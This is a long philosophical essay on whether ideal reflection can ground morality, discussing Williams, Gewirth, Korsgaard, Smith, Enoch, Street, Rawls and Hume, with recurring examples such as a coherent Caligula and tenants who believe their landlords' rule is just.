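Williams accepts its starting point. When people act, they usually want to bring something about, not just to see it happen, so they have a general want that others not frustrate them. They also want an adequate range of wants, since a person might be able to do everything she wants only because she wants so little. Anna could then reason as follows:

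1. I have purposes.
2. I need freedom to pursue these or any other purposes.
3. So I must claim a right to my basic freedom, which means that others ought not to interfere with it.
4. My only ground for this claim is that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Other agents have the same ground, so I ought not to interfere with their freedom.

If this works, anyone who acts at all is committed to a morality of rights and duties.

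Williams accepts the last step, because if a consideration is enough to establish a right in Anna's case, it is enough in anyone's. He objects to the third step. It is reasonable for Anna to demand that Ben leave her alone, and she must agree that it is just as reasonable for him to demand the same of her. But "reasonable" here means only that the demand makes sense given what Ben needs. Anna can accept that and still have no reason to comply, just as a bidder at an auction can see that a rival's bid is sensible and still try to outbid him.

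Gewirth argued that an agent who doesn't claim the right would have to admit that others *may* interfere with her, which no agent could accept. Williams replies that this is true only if she is making rules. When a legal system doesn't mention an activity, we can usually assume the law permits it. But Anna might make no rules. She could then lock her door without either forbidding Ben to interfere or permitting him to. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down.

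Gewirth also thought that agents must regard what they pursue as good, and therefore their freedom as good. Williams denies that wanting something always involves thinking it good. He allows that Anna may have to regard her freedom as good *for her*, since it is one of her basic interests, but Ben doesn't have to agree that her freedom is a good thing.

I think Williams is right about this argument, though it has more force against most people than he suggests. Most of us resent being pushed around, rather than merely disliking it, and think the other person has wronged us. Anyone who thinks this has already claimed a right and must grant it to others. But the argument was supposed to apply to every agent, and it doesn't apply to someone who defends his interests without ever feeling wronged.

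### Does stepping back make us impartial?

A more Kantian argument starts from what agents can do rather than what they need. Someone who acts for reasons can step back from her desires and ask whether to act on them. It may seem that she then takes up nobody's standpoint in particular, and that from there she should favour rules that harmonise everyone's interests.

Williams thinks this is roughly right for beliefs. If Anna wonders whether strontium is a metal, asking what *she* should think is the same as asking what anyone should think on her evidence. She is looking for the truth, and her true beliefs must be consistent with other people's true beliefs. But when she wonders what to do, the resulting action will be hers and will come partly from her desires. Stepping back from those desires doesn't turn her into someone who lacks them. If it did, it would be hard to explain why this detached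 self should want anybody's desires to be satisfied. She would have the same problem as the ideal observer who was informed and impartial but had no further motive.

### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard also starts from our ability to step back, but she tries to explain how particular attachments commit us to something universal. Suppose Anna wants to leave work early to visit her brother. Because she can question this desire, she needs to decide whether it gives her a reason to go. Korsgaard thinks Anna relies on a *practical identity* to decide, a description under which she values herself. As a sister she has a reason to go, and as an engineer with a deadline she may have a reason to stay.

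Korsgaard admits that the argument is only formal at this stage. It requires Anna to have some principle for choosing between her desires, but an egoist has one, and so does someone who treats whatever he wants at the moment as a reason.

Korsgaard next asks why Anna should treat being a sister as a source of reasons at all. Part of the answer is that she needs *some* practical identity, because without one she would have no reasons and couldn't act. She has this need because she is human, which for Korsgaard means being a reflective animal that has to act for reasons. So if Anna lets any of her particular identities guide her, she is treating this human need as important, and she must value herself simply as a human being.

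One of two objections to the argument that Korsgaard (2021) discusses in *Valuing Our Humanity* is that the source of all value need not be valuable itself. She now answers that valuing a person normally consists in treating what matters to that person as important. People who pursue something just because it matters to them already treat themselves this way, so Korsgaard no longer needs a general principle about the sources of value.

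This is an improvement, but it doesn't remove the other doubt, about whether Anna must value everyone's humanity if she values her own. Pursuing her own interests shows at most that she values herself.

In 1996 Korsgaard accepted that consistency doesn't close this gap, since it requires me to admit only that your humanity gives *you* reasons. She argued instead that reasons are public by nature, and that people can share them as they can share meanings. She drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there couldn't be a language that only one person could understand, because words have meaning only if someone could use them incorrectly. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you understand that he is giving you a reason to stop, and you can't hear his words as mere noise.

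That seems a good description of how most people would respond. But to understand his words you need only recognise that *he* has a reason to want you to stop, just as the bidder at the auction understands her rival's reasons.

### The coherent Caligula

In a 1999 discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent version of the emperor Caligula, whose aim is to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs about his victims, takes effective means to his end, and has no other desires that conflict with it. Constitutivists need to explain what mistake he is making.

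Sharon Street discussed Caligula in a 2009 paper that is mainly about Derek Parfit's man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post about Street's paper, describes one interpretation in which this man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. His earlier and later selves are in conflict, and a constitutivist might say that he fails to be a single agent with a stable plan. But the constitutivist can't make this criticism of Caligula, who wants the same thing every day.

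He also has answers to the arguments so far. He needs freedom and employs guards to protect it, but he doesn't claim that anyone has a duty to respect it. He can identify with his role as a tormentor and value himself as the source of his reasons. When a victim begs him to stop, he hears a plea rather than mere noise. Like Williams's sadist, he understands what the victim feels, and he is pleased that the victim has such a strong reason to want him to stop.

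Korsgaard responded to a less extreme case, G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. She accepted that the code gives him real obligations of a kind, but she thought if he reflected far enough, he would come to value humanity and see that he should give up the role. But Caligula might reflect that far and still value only his own humanity, and Korsgaard's reply works only if she has already shown that this is impossible.

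Someone might instead deny that Caligula is possible, perhaps because they agree with R. M. Hare that anyone who fully understood suffering would want to prevent it. Hare's view relies on a special sense of "understand". Street, whose theory makes a person's reasons depend on that person's values, thinks such characters are much stranger than they first appear. A real sadist usually has other concerns that his cruelty damages, such as wanting people to love him, and we may be imagining someone like that instead of Caligula. This is a fair warning about the example, but it doesn't help the constitutivist much, because she needs Caligula to be impossible or mistaken, and he could be very strange without being either.

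### Smith's fully rational agents

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith tried to avoid this result by asking more of a rational agent. He held that what we have reason to do is what fully rational versions of ourselves would want us to do. Like Williams, he required true beliefs and good deliberation, but he thought that good deliberation also includes making one's desires more coherent and unified. If Anna wants to relieve her brother's pain and her neighbour's pain, she may acquire a general desire to relieve pain, which makes sense of both desires and extends to people she had ignored.

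Smith claimed everyone who completed this process would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He thought reasons couldn't depend on which desires a person happened to start with, and he drew some hope of agreement from past successes in moral argument.

Caligula's desires are unified, since one general desire explains all the rest. A new sympathy for his victims would only introduce a conflict. If unity is what matters, he seems more rational than Anna, who cares about her brother, her garden and her work and often can't do justice to them all. He is also a bigger problem for Smith's theory than for one that lets reasons vary from person to person. Smith accepted that reasons of the kind he had in mind exist only if fully rational people would agree. So if Caligula is fully rational, his dissent means that even Anna lacks such a reason not to torture people,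 much as in Firth's theory one dissenting ideal observer could block a verdict.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that his 1994 account of how we can criticise intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake) was wrong. He thinks the metaphysics of agency offers a more promising account, an approach he had been developing for over a decade.

Smith (2013) calls this a constitutivist theory of reasons. Smith treats agents, like toasters, as a kind of thing that comes with a standard for being a good one. Agents learn about the world and satisfy their desires in it, and an ideal agent is as good as possible at both. These abilities can conflict. If a man wants to believe that his business is thriving, whether or not it is, he must read the accounts to learn the truth but may have to avoid them to satisfy his desire. Smith infers that an ideal agent would also want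 not to interfere with the exercise of her own rational capacities. Since she will need those capacities later, she would want to help ensure that she has them.

Smith then argues that it would be arbitrary for an ideal agent to limit these desires to herself. She would want to help *all* rational agents to have their capacities, and not to interfere when they exercise them. Smith still thinks that our reasons depend on what our ideal versions would want, so he concludes that everyone has reason to help and not interfere, whatever they desire. On this view, Caligula isn't an ideal agent, even though he is coherent.

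This argument gets much more content out of agency than a demand for coherence does, but two of its steps are questionable. The man with the failing business could resolve his conflict by losing the wish to deceive himself, without gaining any new desire. Smith could reply that the man would then be reliable only by luck, since the wish might come back. The step from oneself to others is harder to defend. Caligula relies on his future self to carry out his plans, but he doesn't rely on his victims in that way. From his point of view, that is a good reason to protect his own capacities and not theirs.

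Michael Bukowski rejects more of the argument. He objects that Smith needs indefensible premises to show that ideal agents have these desires, and that Smith's account of reasons can't explain why the desires matter to the rest of us. *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* defends Smith on both points.

### Could someone decline to be an agent?

Suppose one of these arguments succeeds, and Caligula can't be a proper agent while he torments people. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, argues that Caligula could still ask why he should care about being a proper agent. Similarly, if you move your knight along a diagonal, you aren't playing chess, but this gives you a reason to move it correctly only if you have a reason to play chess.

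Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, who is very like an agent but lacks the aim that constitutivists say agents must have. For Korsgaard, that aim is to make oneself into a unified self. The shmagent answers, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like" (quoted in Ferrero 2009, *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*), and is happy to perform "shmactions" instead of actions. Enoch argues that if the shmagent needs a reason to be an agent, that reason can't come from the rules of agency, so constitutivism can't be a complete account of reasons.

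Ferrero replies that a chess player can leave the game to think about whether to go on playing, but thinking about whether to be an agent is itself an exercise of agency. People can stop being agents, for instance by falling asleep, and can even do so on purpose, but deciding to stop is still something they do as agents. So if the shmagent is really asking for a reason, he is already an agent, and if he isn't, his words are not an objection.

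Enoch considers a shmagent who can't opt out of agency but takes part half-heartedly, without accepting its aims. Ferrero accepts that someone can play chess this way, for example by going through the motions while a gunman watches. But he argues that pretending is itself an intentional action that requires agency, so nobody can merely pretend to be an agent.

Korsgaard's own reply to the worry is similar. She thinks human beings cannot avoid choosing, because someone who sees several options and does nothing has still chosen to do nothing.

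David Velleman, who thinks that agents aim to make sense of what they do, answers a related charge of circularity. As Ferrero reports his view, asking whether the standards of correct practical reasoning are correct by those same standards makes no more sense than asking whether the rules of chess are legal moves. We can ask whether we have reason to follow the standards, but we have to use them to answer. Ferrero adds that nothing guarantees the answer will be yes. Velleman also concedes what he calls a mild version of shmagency. One person might make sense of her life as a story and another by looking for psychological causes, and nothing in the nature of agency settles which they should do.

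Another reply, from *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, is that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons for action even if they had no further reason to be agents. Similarly, a father has a reason to feed his baby whether or not he had any reason to become a father. Smith can say something similar. On his account, what we have reason to do just is what our ideal versions would want us to do, so someone who asks for a reason is already asking what their ideal version would want. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also holds that philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection, because both sides misunderstood where agency's norms get their authority.

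These replies seem to me to show that constitutivists don't need a reason from outside agency. But Ferrero defends only a very general idea of agency, as the capacity to act in response to reasons and to ask for and give them. He deliberately leaves aside whether substantive norms follow from it. Caligula has this capacity, since he considers how best to cause suffering and can explain his reasons to his guards.

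More would follow from a richer account of agency, such as Korsgaard's or Smith's. But Caligula could then say that he is an agent in Ferrero's sense and doesn't care whether he meets the more demanding standard. Ferrero treats this kind of reply as an objection to a particular conception of agency, not to constitutivism in general. That is fair, but a constitutivist who wants moral conclusions needs a particular conception. So the empty-or-parochial dilemma returns in the choice of what "agent" means. Nobody can escape the general conception, but it seems to select no values, and Caligula may be able to do without a conception rich enough to select them.

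### How much content is left?

Some norms seem to bind Caligula. Suppose he intends to torment a senator in Capua and knows that he must leave Rome today to do it. If he neither leaves nor gives up the plan, he is failing by his own standards. But he can fix this by either leaving or giving up the plan. The norm requires his intentions to fit together, but it doesn't require him to have any particular intention. The same is true of norms against contradictory beliefs and incompatible plans. An idealisation procedure can include all of these norms without being parochial, but they don't select any values.

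Agency probably also supports a more substantive claim, that anyone with long-term projects has reason to look after her freedom, her sanity and her ability to find things out. This isn't trivial, since it counts against a person who lets others control everything she reads when her own projects depend on knowing the truth. But she has reason to protect these things only as far as her projects need them. A mother might give up her freedom to save her child, and Caligula might give up his life for one last massacre. Smith's argument, if it worked, would also show that an ideal agent would care about her rational capacities for their own sake. I find that part more plausible than the part about other people.

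People who depend on each other also have reason to protect one another's capacities. Most of us depend on many people, so this would support much ordinary cooperation. An emperor with a loyal army depends on fewer people, and this reason doesn't limit how he treats the rest.

A full morality would require an argument that valuing his own needs commits Caligula to valuing everybody's, and none of the arguments here shows that without assuming something he can reject. Even a successful argument would leave a lot undecided. Smith's ideal agents would help people and not interfere with them, but a reservoir that gives a town water and drives villagers from their homes helps some people and interferes with others. Philosophers who value humanity also sometimes disagree about what else this commits them to. Kant concluded that other animals are not ends in themselves, whereas Korsgaard now argues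 that valuing ourselves commits us to treating every sentient animal as an end in itself.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miranda Fricker views this sort of gap more positively. She reads Williams as affirming an "ethical freedom", because if rationality leaves open much of how we should live, people can shape their lives to suit their own characters. The scholar and the politician can both welcome that. But Caligula has the same freedom, so anyone who criticises him must appeal to values he doesn't share.

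## Is it a defect to start from our own outlook?

The parochial objection to a standard is that someone like Caligula can reject it without error. But some philosophers think there is nothing wrong with starting from your own outlook. They argue that nobody can start from anywhere else, and that people can still correct much of what they think by relying on the rest.

### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

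John Rawls gave the best-known account of how to do this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called the result *reflective equilibrium*, the state we reach by adjusting our particular judgements and general principles to each other until they fit. He took the idea from Nelson Goodman, who had observed that we reject a rule of inference if it permits inferences we won't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we won't give up.

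Rawls started with *considered judgements*, which exclude any we make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when we stand to gain from the answer. Suppose Anna thinks she would have to wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruined her shoes. She also thinks she needn't give the price of the shoes to a charity that would save a child abroad. She tries out the principle that people must prevent a death when they can do so with little sacrifice. This fits her first judgement but not her second. She could keep the second judgement by limiting the principle to people nearby, but she also thinks that a radio operator who picks up a distress call from a thousand miles away must pass it on. If she can't find some other difference between the cases, her judgements about the pond and the radio may lead her to conclude that she should give the money.

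So far Anna has looked only for principles that fit her judgements with the fewest changes, which is *narrow* reflective equilibrium. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels developed in a 1979 paper, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories about, for example, psychology and how societies work. She might learn that people respond more strongly to one victim they can see than to many they know only as a number, and suspect that this explains her original view of charity. Daniels wanted the background theories to have some support independent of the judgements under examination, since otherwise they would just repeat those judgements in another form.

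Rawls offered reflective equilibrium as a way to justify principles, not as an account of what makes them true. A constitutive theorist can turn it into an idealised-reflection standard by saying that the valuable things are those we would value in wide equilibrium. Our starting judgements give this standard plenty of content, so it isn't empty, but critics doubt that content from this source deserves any trust.

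### What if the starting judgements are terrible?

Brandt thought the method only makes people's existing beliefs more coherent. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, he argued that holding a moral conviction firmly does not make it more credible than a fiction, and asked why one coherent set of fictions should be better than another.

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?*, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) illustrate the problem with a man whose considered judgement is that people must occasionally kill someone at random. He holds this judgement calmly and without hesitation, and he follows the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly. If his other judgements fit this one, or if he gives up those that don't, he may still believe in random killing at the end. A defender of the method could require people to start only from judgements they are justified in holding. But then much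 of the justification for their conclusions would come from whatever justified those starting judgements before they applied the method.

Daniels had replied to Brandt that it was too early to demand an explanation of why moral judgements are reliable. People trusted their eyes long before anyone could explain how vision works, and the theories that explained it relied on observation. Waiting is reasonable on the evidential reading, because moral judgements might turn out to detect something. On the constitutive reading there is nothing independent to detect, so no later theory could vindicate them in that way.

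A more practical reply is that the man is hard to imagine. A real person who believed in random killing would also have views about his own children's safety and about what makes other killings wrong, and in wide equilibrium he would have to reconcile his belief with all of them. That makes the method more powerful than Brandt allowed. But it doesn't guarantee a good result, because Kelly and McGrath can describe a man whose other judgements don't conflict with his belief.

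The critics also face a difficulty, because we call the man's starting judgement terrible on the basis of our own moral judgements, which we haven't derived from anything more secure. Brandt's own cognitive psychotherapy avoids moral judgements at the start, but it can leave cruel wishes in place. So the example of the random killer shows that a constitutive theorist has to decide whose judgements count, not that we could do without starting judgements. If the killer's judgements count, random killing may be valuable for him. If ours count, it isn't, but he can ask why he should defer to our equilibrium.

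### Who are "we"?

Williams doesn't think reflective equilibrium is always at fault for starting from merely local beliefs. He imagines people who are committed to living together and want to agree on ethical questions more than they want to express different outlooks. They wouldn't be satisfied if one group's beliefs simply prevailed, and they want principles they can state in public. It makes sense for these people to save as many of their judgements as they can while working out principles. What matters about the judgements is "that they should be ours", because these people are looking for a way of life for themselves.

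But these conditions describe a particular sort of society. People could settle their disputes by discussion without putting their values into principles, or state principles and leave conflicts between them to judgement in each case. Williams thinks the wish for a more systematic theory expresses a rationalistic ideal that is characteristic of modern societies and isn't simply part of being rational. So the procedure can be as local to a society as the judgements that go into it.

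It is also hard to say who counts as "we". Rawls compared our moral sense to a speaker's sense of grammar, but Williams points out that the two differ when people disagree. If Anna and Ben disagree about whether a sentence is good English, a linguist can conclude that they speak different dialects. If they disagree about whether parents may kill unwanted infants, neither is likely to accept that they just have different moral outlooks. But if "we" includes everyone with whom it would be good to agree, the group keeps growing and shares fewer judgements, which is how contractualism ended up with too little content.

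Williams prefers to ask, as he thinks Hegel did, how people can extend a way of life they already have. This leaves them plenty of room for criticism. Suppose a manager says that he hires anyone clever and reliable, but rejects a clever and reliable woman. He could remove the inconsistency by admitting that he wants someone clever, reliable and male, but he would be just as unfair. Williams thinks it is better to make him reflect on what he is doing. If he wants the job done well, being male is no qualification. More often the manager won't admit that he rejected her because of her sex, and will persuade himself that she had the wrong manner or experience. Showing him that he is deceiving himself doesn't require a general theory of ethics.

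Williams borrows Otto Neurath's image of sailors repairing their ship at sea, who can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Similarly, people can question any of their values while relying on the rest. They may still have nothing to say that would satisfy an outsider. Williams notes that few women regard an early miscarriage as the same thing as the death of a newborn baby. For many people, this distinction matters more than any theory offered to justify it.

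### Street's Humean constructivism

Sharon Street goes further by making a person's own values the source of that person's reasons. *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008) proposes that something is a reason for a person if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. Suppose Anna judges that she must see her brother in hospital tonight, and the last bus leaves at six. She has a reason to catch that bus, even if she hasn't realised it. She can be wrong about her reasons by her own standards if she doesn't know the timetable or is thinking of a different hospital.

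Street thinks these standards bind Anna because of what it is to value something. Suppose Anna says that she has conclusive reason to see her brother and knows that catching the bus is the only way, but insists that she has no reason to catch it. Street would say that Anna doesn't really judge that she has conclusive reason to see him. So anyone who values anything accepts some formal rules, much as Korsgaard thinks. Korsgaard and other Kantian constructivists hope to derive morality from those rules. Street calls her own constructivism *Humean* because she thinks no particular values follow from the rules, so the values a person ends up with depend on the ones she started with. On her view, a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued torturing people would have reason to do it.

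Street accepts this partly because of where she thinks our values came from. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she argued that natural selection strongly influenced what we care about, including our children's survival and returning favours. If there are independent truths about value, it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection to have led us towards them. A realist could reply that our ancestors survived because they recognised these truths, but Street thinks it is simpler to say that people who cared about their children left more descendants, whatever was true about value.

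Enoch and others have replied that if survival is generally good, selection would have pushed us in roughly the right direction. Street objects that this reply assumes one of the value judgements whose reliability is in question. Whichever side is right, her argument shows that the local origins of our values threaten the evidential reading more than the constitutive one. If Anna's values make her brother's recovery important for her, it doesn't take luck for evolution to have led her to the truth about its importance.

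Street's theory settles more questions than reflection based on information and consistency alone, because it also draws on Anna's values. Those values may not settle every question, since her deepest commitments may conflict and more than one way of resolving the conflict may satisfy her. The theory also explicitly limits the authority of its answers to people whose values support them.

### The standards of reflection Williams himself used

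Williams criticised ideal standards but relied on some limited ones, most clearly in his account of *internal reasons*. On this account, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from the motives they already have. These include loyalties, long-term projects and patterns of emotional response as well as ordinary desires. Deliberation can include correcting false beliefs and finding means to ends, but also working out what would make an evening entertaining or how to fit two plans into the same week.

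Williams illustrated the limits of this with Henry James's story *Owen Wingrave*. Owen's family insist that he should join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life and has no motive that enlisting would serve. Williams thought the family are wrong if they mean that Owen has a reason to enlist whatever his motives are. They might bully him into enlisting, but they can't show him that he has overlooked something he cares about.

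Williams offered only a necessary condition for having a reason, so his standard is less ambitious than Street's and gives no general account of value. Its authority is also easier to explain than an ideal adviser's, because Owen could in principle do the deliberating himself and would recognise the motives he ended up with.

His second standard, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), is for beliefs that support unequal power. He developed it from the tradition of *critical theory*, which studies how societies lead people to accept arrangements that harm them. The test is whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Suppose that tenants on a large estate believe their landlords' rule is just. They might reason as follows:

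1. We believe this only because the landlords and their priests taught it to us.
2. The priests have the authority to teach it only if the arrangement is just.
3. We can explain why the priests believe in their own authority without supposing that the arrangement is just.

The tenants then have no reason to accept the priests' word. Williams thought they should not just doubt the arrangement but conclude that it is unjust. Without the story that justified it, the arrangement rests only on some people's power over others, and he took it to be a universal principle that coercion can't justify itself.

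The test doesn't condemn every belief that people acquire from someone powerful. Children often learn geography under compulsion, but teachers would have little reason to teach where the Andes are unless what they taught was at least probably right, and the lessons give children some idea of how to check it in other ways. Williams also rejected Jürgen Habermas's proposal to ask what people would agree on in a discussion free of improper power, because he didn't think anyone could say in general, in advance, which kinds of power were improper. Even a good teacher has power over her pupils, if only the power to persuade them.

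This supplies part of what seemed missing when Williams compared ethics with science. It explains how a belief about justice can go wrong without requiring a theory of what makes such beliefs true. The explanation also starts from something the tenants already accept, which is that they trust the priests for their supposed authority. But the test mainly removes beliefs, so the tenants may discover that the old story is worthless and still disagree about whether to divide the land or farm it in common.

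The result also depends on what the tenants still believe while they reflect. If they still believe that God appointed the priests, the landlords' rule may pass the test. If an outsider replaces all their religious beliefs with her own, the test adds nothing to her disapproval. Williams therefore imagined people questioning their beliefs gradually. A tenant who says that God appointed the priests can ask how he knows this, and if he learned it from the same priests, he is relying on their word to justify their authority.

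Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that this test conflicts with Williams's *political realism*, his attempt to derive political norms from practices inherent in political life. Aytac treats the test as an epistemic criterion, one that concerns whether people have good grounds for belief. The conflict needn't trouble theorists who aren't political realists, but they do have to explain why anyone should care about passing the test. That is easy to explain to people who want to know whether their society is just, but harder to explain to someone who thinks a stable society needs a few myths. Williams admitted that this view wasn't foolish, and said only that we can live in the hope that it is false.

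### Can commitment survive reflection?

Even values that pass this test may seem less secure once people know that others live differently and aren't mistaken. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams rejects two common ideas about how people could remain convinced of their values. One is that they need certainty, but faith in moral knowledge won't help people who disagree about what is certain. The other is that they simply have to decide, but someone who is uncertain about ethics is also uncertain what to decide, and a conviction they could adopt at will would hardly be a conviction.

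Williams suggests that people need *confidence*, which depends on upbringing, institutions and public discussion. A person can have it when her society doesn't, but she will probably be more self-conscious about her values if nobody around her shares them. Philosophers can't tell us how to produce it, because that is a social and psychological question. He adds that confidence is only one good among others, and that a society that tried to protect it by suppressing argument would probably fail and would lose other goods.

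Confidence in an outlook isn't evidence that the outlook is good, since slave-owning societies had plenty of confidence in theirs. So confidence can't replace criticism. At most it explains how people might carry on after they have criticised their outlook.

Smyth, in *The inevitability of inauthenticity*, doubts that they can do this without some loss. He takes up Williams's remark that "ethical thought has no chance of being everything it seems" and argues that any attempt to justify a commitment from outside may weaken it, not just the discovery that our values are contingent. On his interpretation, Anna steps back from her loyalty to Ben by imagining how she would justify it to someone who shares some of her other values but not this one. She can't rely on Ben's jokes or their years of friendship, because they don't move the person she is imagining. She has to say that loyalty is good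 for something else, such as making people secure, which may be true but isn't why she sticks by Ben.

People often combine both kinds of thought easily, as Smyth accepts, but they run into trouble when the two conflict. He uses Edward Craig's example of people who install a ruler to protect them from early and violent death. A rebellion breaks out, and one of them is ordered to fight. If he is loyal only because the ruler keeps him safe, he should run away. But if everyone does that, the ruler can't protect anybody, so the arrangement works only if its members have a loyalty that goes beyond their reason for setting it up.

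This is a serious objection to Williams in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes much of his work as an attempt to explain how moral theorising can avoid alienating people from their deepest values. Williams complained that utilitarians such as Hare make us see our own loyalties as useful devices. Smyth argues that if all outside justification has this effect, it can't be a special fault of utilitarianism. He finds the same problem in *Truth and Truthfulness*, where Williams defended truthfulness by relating it to other things we value, such as science and freedom from tyranny.

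Smyth also argues that the problem arises for *subjectivism*, which makes a person's justification depend on their own values. Williams imagined a version of the painter Gauguin who leaves his family for his art. The prospect of the paintings moves this man, not the fact that he wants to paint them. Someone could raise the same objection to Street. Anna visits the hospital because her brother is ill, and it would be odd for her to think about her own evaluative standpoint. Street can answer that Anna's values explain why his illness gives her a reason, and that she doesn't have to think about this explanation on the way there. This is a good answer for everyday deliberation. But one day Anna may ask whether her brother really matters or whether she just happens to care about him, and then she will have to think about the explanation.

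Whether that thought weakens her commitment seems to depend on what she learns. Most people know that they would have loved somebody else if they had moved to a different town at twenty, and they don't love their partners any less for it. A woman who learns that her husband won her affection with lies about his past may well love him less. Both examples concern how love came about, but only the lies give her a reason for doubt that she herself would recognise. The critical theory test works the same way. So Smyth seems right that people can't make their commitments fully transparent and expect nothing to change, but it doesn't follow that knowing their values are contingent will always undermine those values.

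Smyth doesn't think that Williams's opponents can avoid the problem by ignoring the inside view. A utilitarian who says that suffering is bad relies on finding it bad when she thinks about it, so she too has to start from something she already cares about. According to Smyth, the best advice Williams could have given is that people go back to living by their commitments, without thinking that only a theory justifies them.

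### What to say to someone who starts elsewhere

In a later paper on blame, Williams discussed a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. We may be right to call him selfish, brutal and ungrateful. But Williams denied that the man has a reason to treat her better if no sound deliberation from his motives would lead him to do so. Such cases may be rarer than they seem. The man may want the respect of people who despise how he behaves, and their blame can then give him a motive from which to deliberate.

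Much the same is true of disagreements between societies. The landlords may have false beliefs about their tenants, or religious ideas that the tenants can use against them. Wide reflective equilibrium and the critical theory test can help because they work from beliefs and ideas the other side already has. If the other side has no beliefs or ideas that can be used this way, Street and Williams can still say that they are cruel and that we have reason to stop them, but not that they have reasoned badly. This isn't a defect in a standard people use to reform their own way of life, but it leaves them with less to say when they impose the standard on someone else.

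People in the distant future can't answer us. Williams thinks we shouldn't try to bind them to our values, because we would have to believe, wrongly, that those values were objective. He would pass on our knowledge and the practice of free inquiry, though he admits this also favours some ways of life over others. This restraint is attractive, but it doesn't clearly follow from his view. Someone who hates slavery cares about whoever might be enslaved, including people born five hundred years from now. She can want to prevent slavery then without believing that her values are objective, just as she can oppose it now without believing that.

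## Can one standard speak for many people?

Someone who reflects from within her own outlook may reach conclusions that people who don't share it have little reason to accept. Some philosophers try to avoid this by building several people's perspectives into the procedure from the start. But they have to decide what to take from each person, such as feelings, interests, arguments or wishes, and how to combine these into one verdict. Either decision can reflect a particular outlook.

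### Hume's general point of view

Hume says that virtue is whatever gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord (1994) argues in *On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be* that Hume had a much more ordinary spectator in mind than an ideal observer, and that his theory is better for it. Readers often take Hume for an early ideal observer theorist because he defines virtue by a spectator's approval.

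Hume bases moral judgement on sympathy, which weakens with distance. An employer may feel more warmly towards his hard-working servant than towards the Roman statesman Brutus, without thinking the servant is the better man. If people praised and blamed others purely as they felt, they would constantly disagree, and their verdicts would change whenever their situations did. This could happen even if nobody were selfish, since two parents who each sympathise with their own child can easily end up in conflict.

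Hume's remedy is for everyone to judge a person's character from a common point of view. The spectator sympathises with the person judged and with the "narrow circle" of people who have dealings with him, and asks what pleasure or pain a character like his usually brings them. She ignores luck, so a generous man in prison still counts as generous even though he can't help anyone. Her feelings may not fully follow her verdict, but she can correct for her position when she speaks, just as she doesn't call a tower small merely because it looks small from a distance.

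An ideal observer would respond to the effects of a person's character on everybody. Sayre-McCord objects that people adopt a moral standard to resolve their conflicts, and this one probably wouldn't. If Anna and Ben disagree about what a politician's ambition has done to the world, they will also disagree about what an ideal observer would think of it. They can more easily find out how the politician treats his family and colleagues. Sayre-McCord accepts that the objection isn't conclusive, since people's best guesses about the ideal observer might agree well enough to settle their disputes. Kawall, who thinks we can predict the observer's reactions in ordinary cases, would presumably say that they do.

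The general point of view isn't empty, because the circle's pleasures and pains give the spectator plenty to respond to, but the choice of circle makes it parochial. Hume thought that we judge statesmen by their effects on their own country, so a minister who enriches his country by plundering its neighbour might count as virtuous. Sayre-McCord replies that anyone who wants a wider circle has to explain why we should care about people for whom we feel no sympathy or other concern. That is a fair challenge to a critic who thinks pleasure matters no matter whose it is, but the plundered neighbours can object without relying on that view. If the two peoples trade and negotiate but can't agree about whether the minister is a good man, they face the same problem that led Hume to look for a common point of view. His own reasoning therefore supports widening the circle, at least as far as people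 have dealings with each other.

The members of the circle also bring their expectations. Hume argued that people demand chastity more strictly of women than of men because fathers want to be sure their children are their own. A spectator who sympathises with those fathers will tend to approve of the demand, so Elder Jones could use Hume's procedure without changing his mind about Matilda.

### Rawls's original position

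Rawls starts from people's interests, but hides from them which interests are theirs. In *A Theory of Justice*, he imagines people choosing principles for their society's institutions in an *original position*, behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know general facts, including the findings of the social sciences, but not their own class, talents or tastes. Each of them wants to do as well as possible for herself, but she can't rig the rules in her own favour because she might turn out to be anyone. Since the veil gives everyone the same information and they all have the same aim, they have nothing to bargain over, and one person could choose for all of them.

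Rawls argues that his parties would choose equal basic liberties for everyone. They would allow social and economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst off as much as possible and were attached to positions that everyone had a fair chance of getting. They would reach this result by using the *maximin* rule, which ranks options by their worst outcomes. Suppose that a society of 100 people enslaves one of them, whose life is worth 0 to her, while the other 99 have lives worth 10. In another society, everyone's life is worth 6. Harsanyi's chooser, who goes by the average, would risk slavery by choosing the first society, where the average is 9.9. Rawls's parties would choose the second, because the worst life there is worth 6 rather than 0.

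Rawls argues that the parties would choose cautiously because they have no probabilities to work with, care little about gains above a decent minimum, and face some outcomes that nobody could accept. Williams agrees that even a very small number of slaves is unacceptable, but doubts that this follows from self-interested choice under ignorance. If the chance of slavery were small enough and the other benefits large enough, it is hard to see why the gamble would be irrational.

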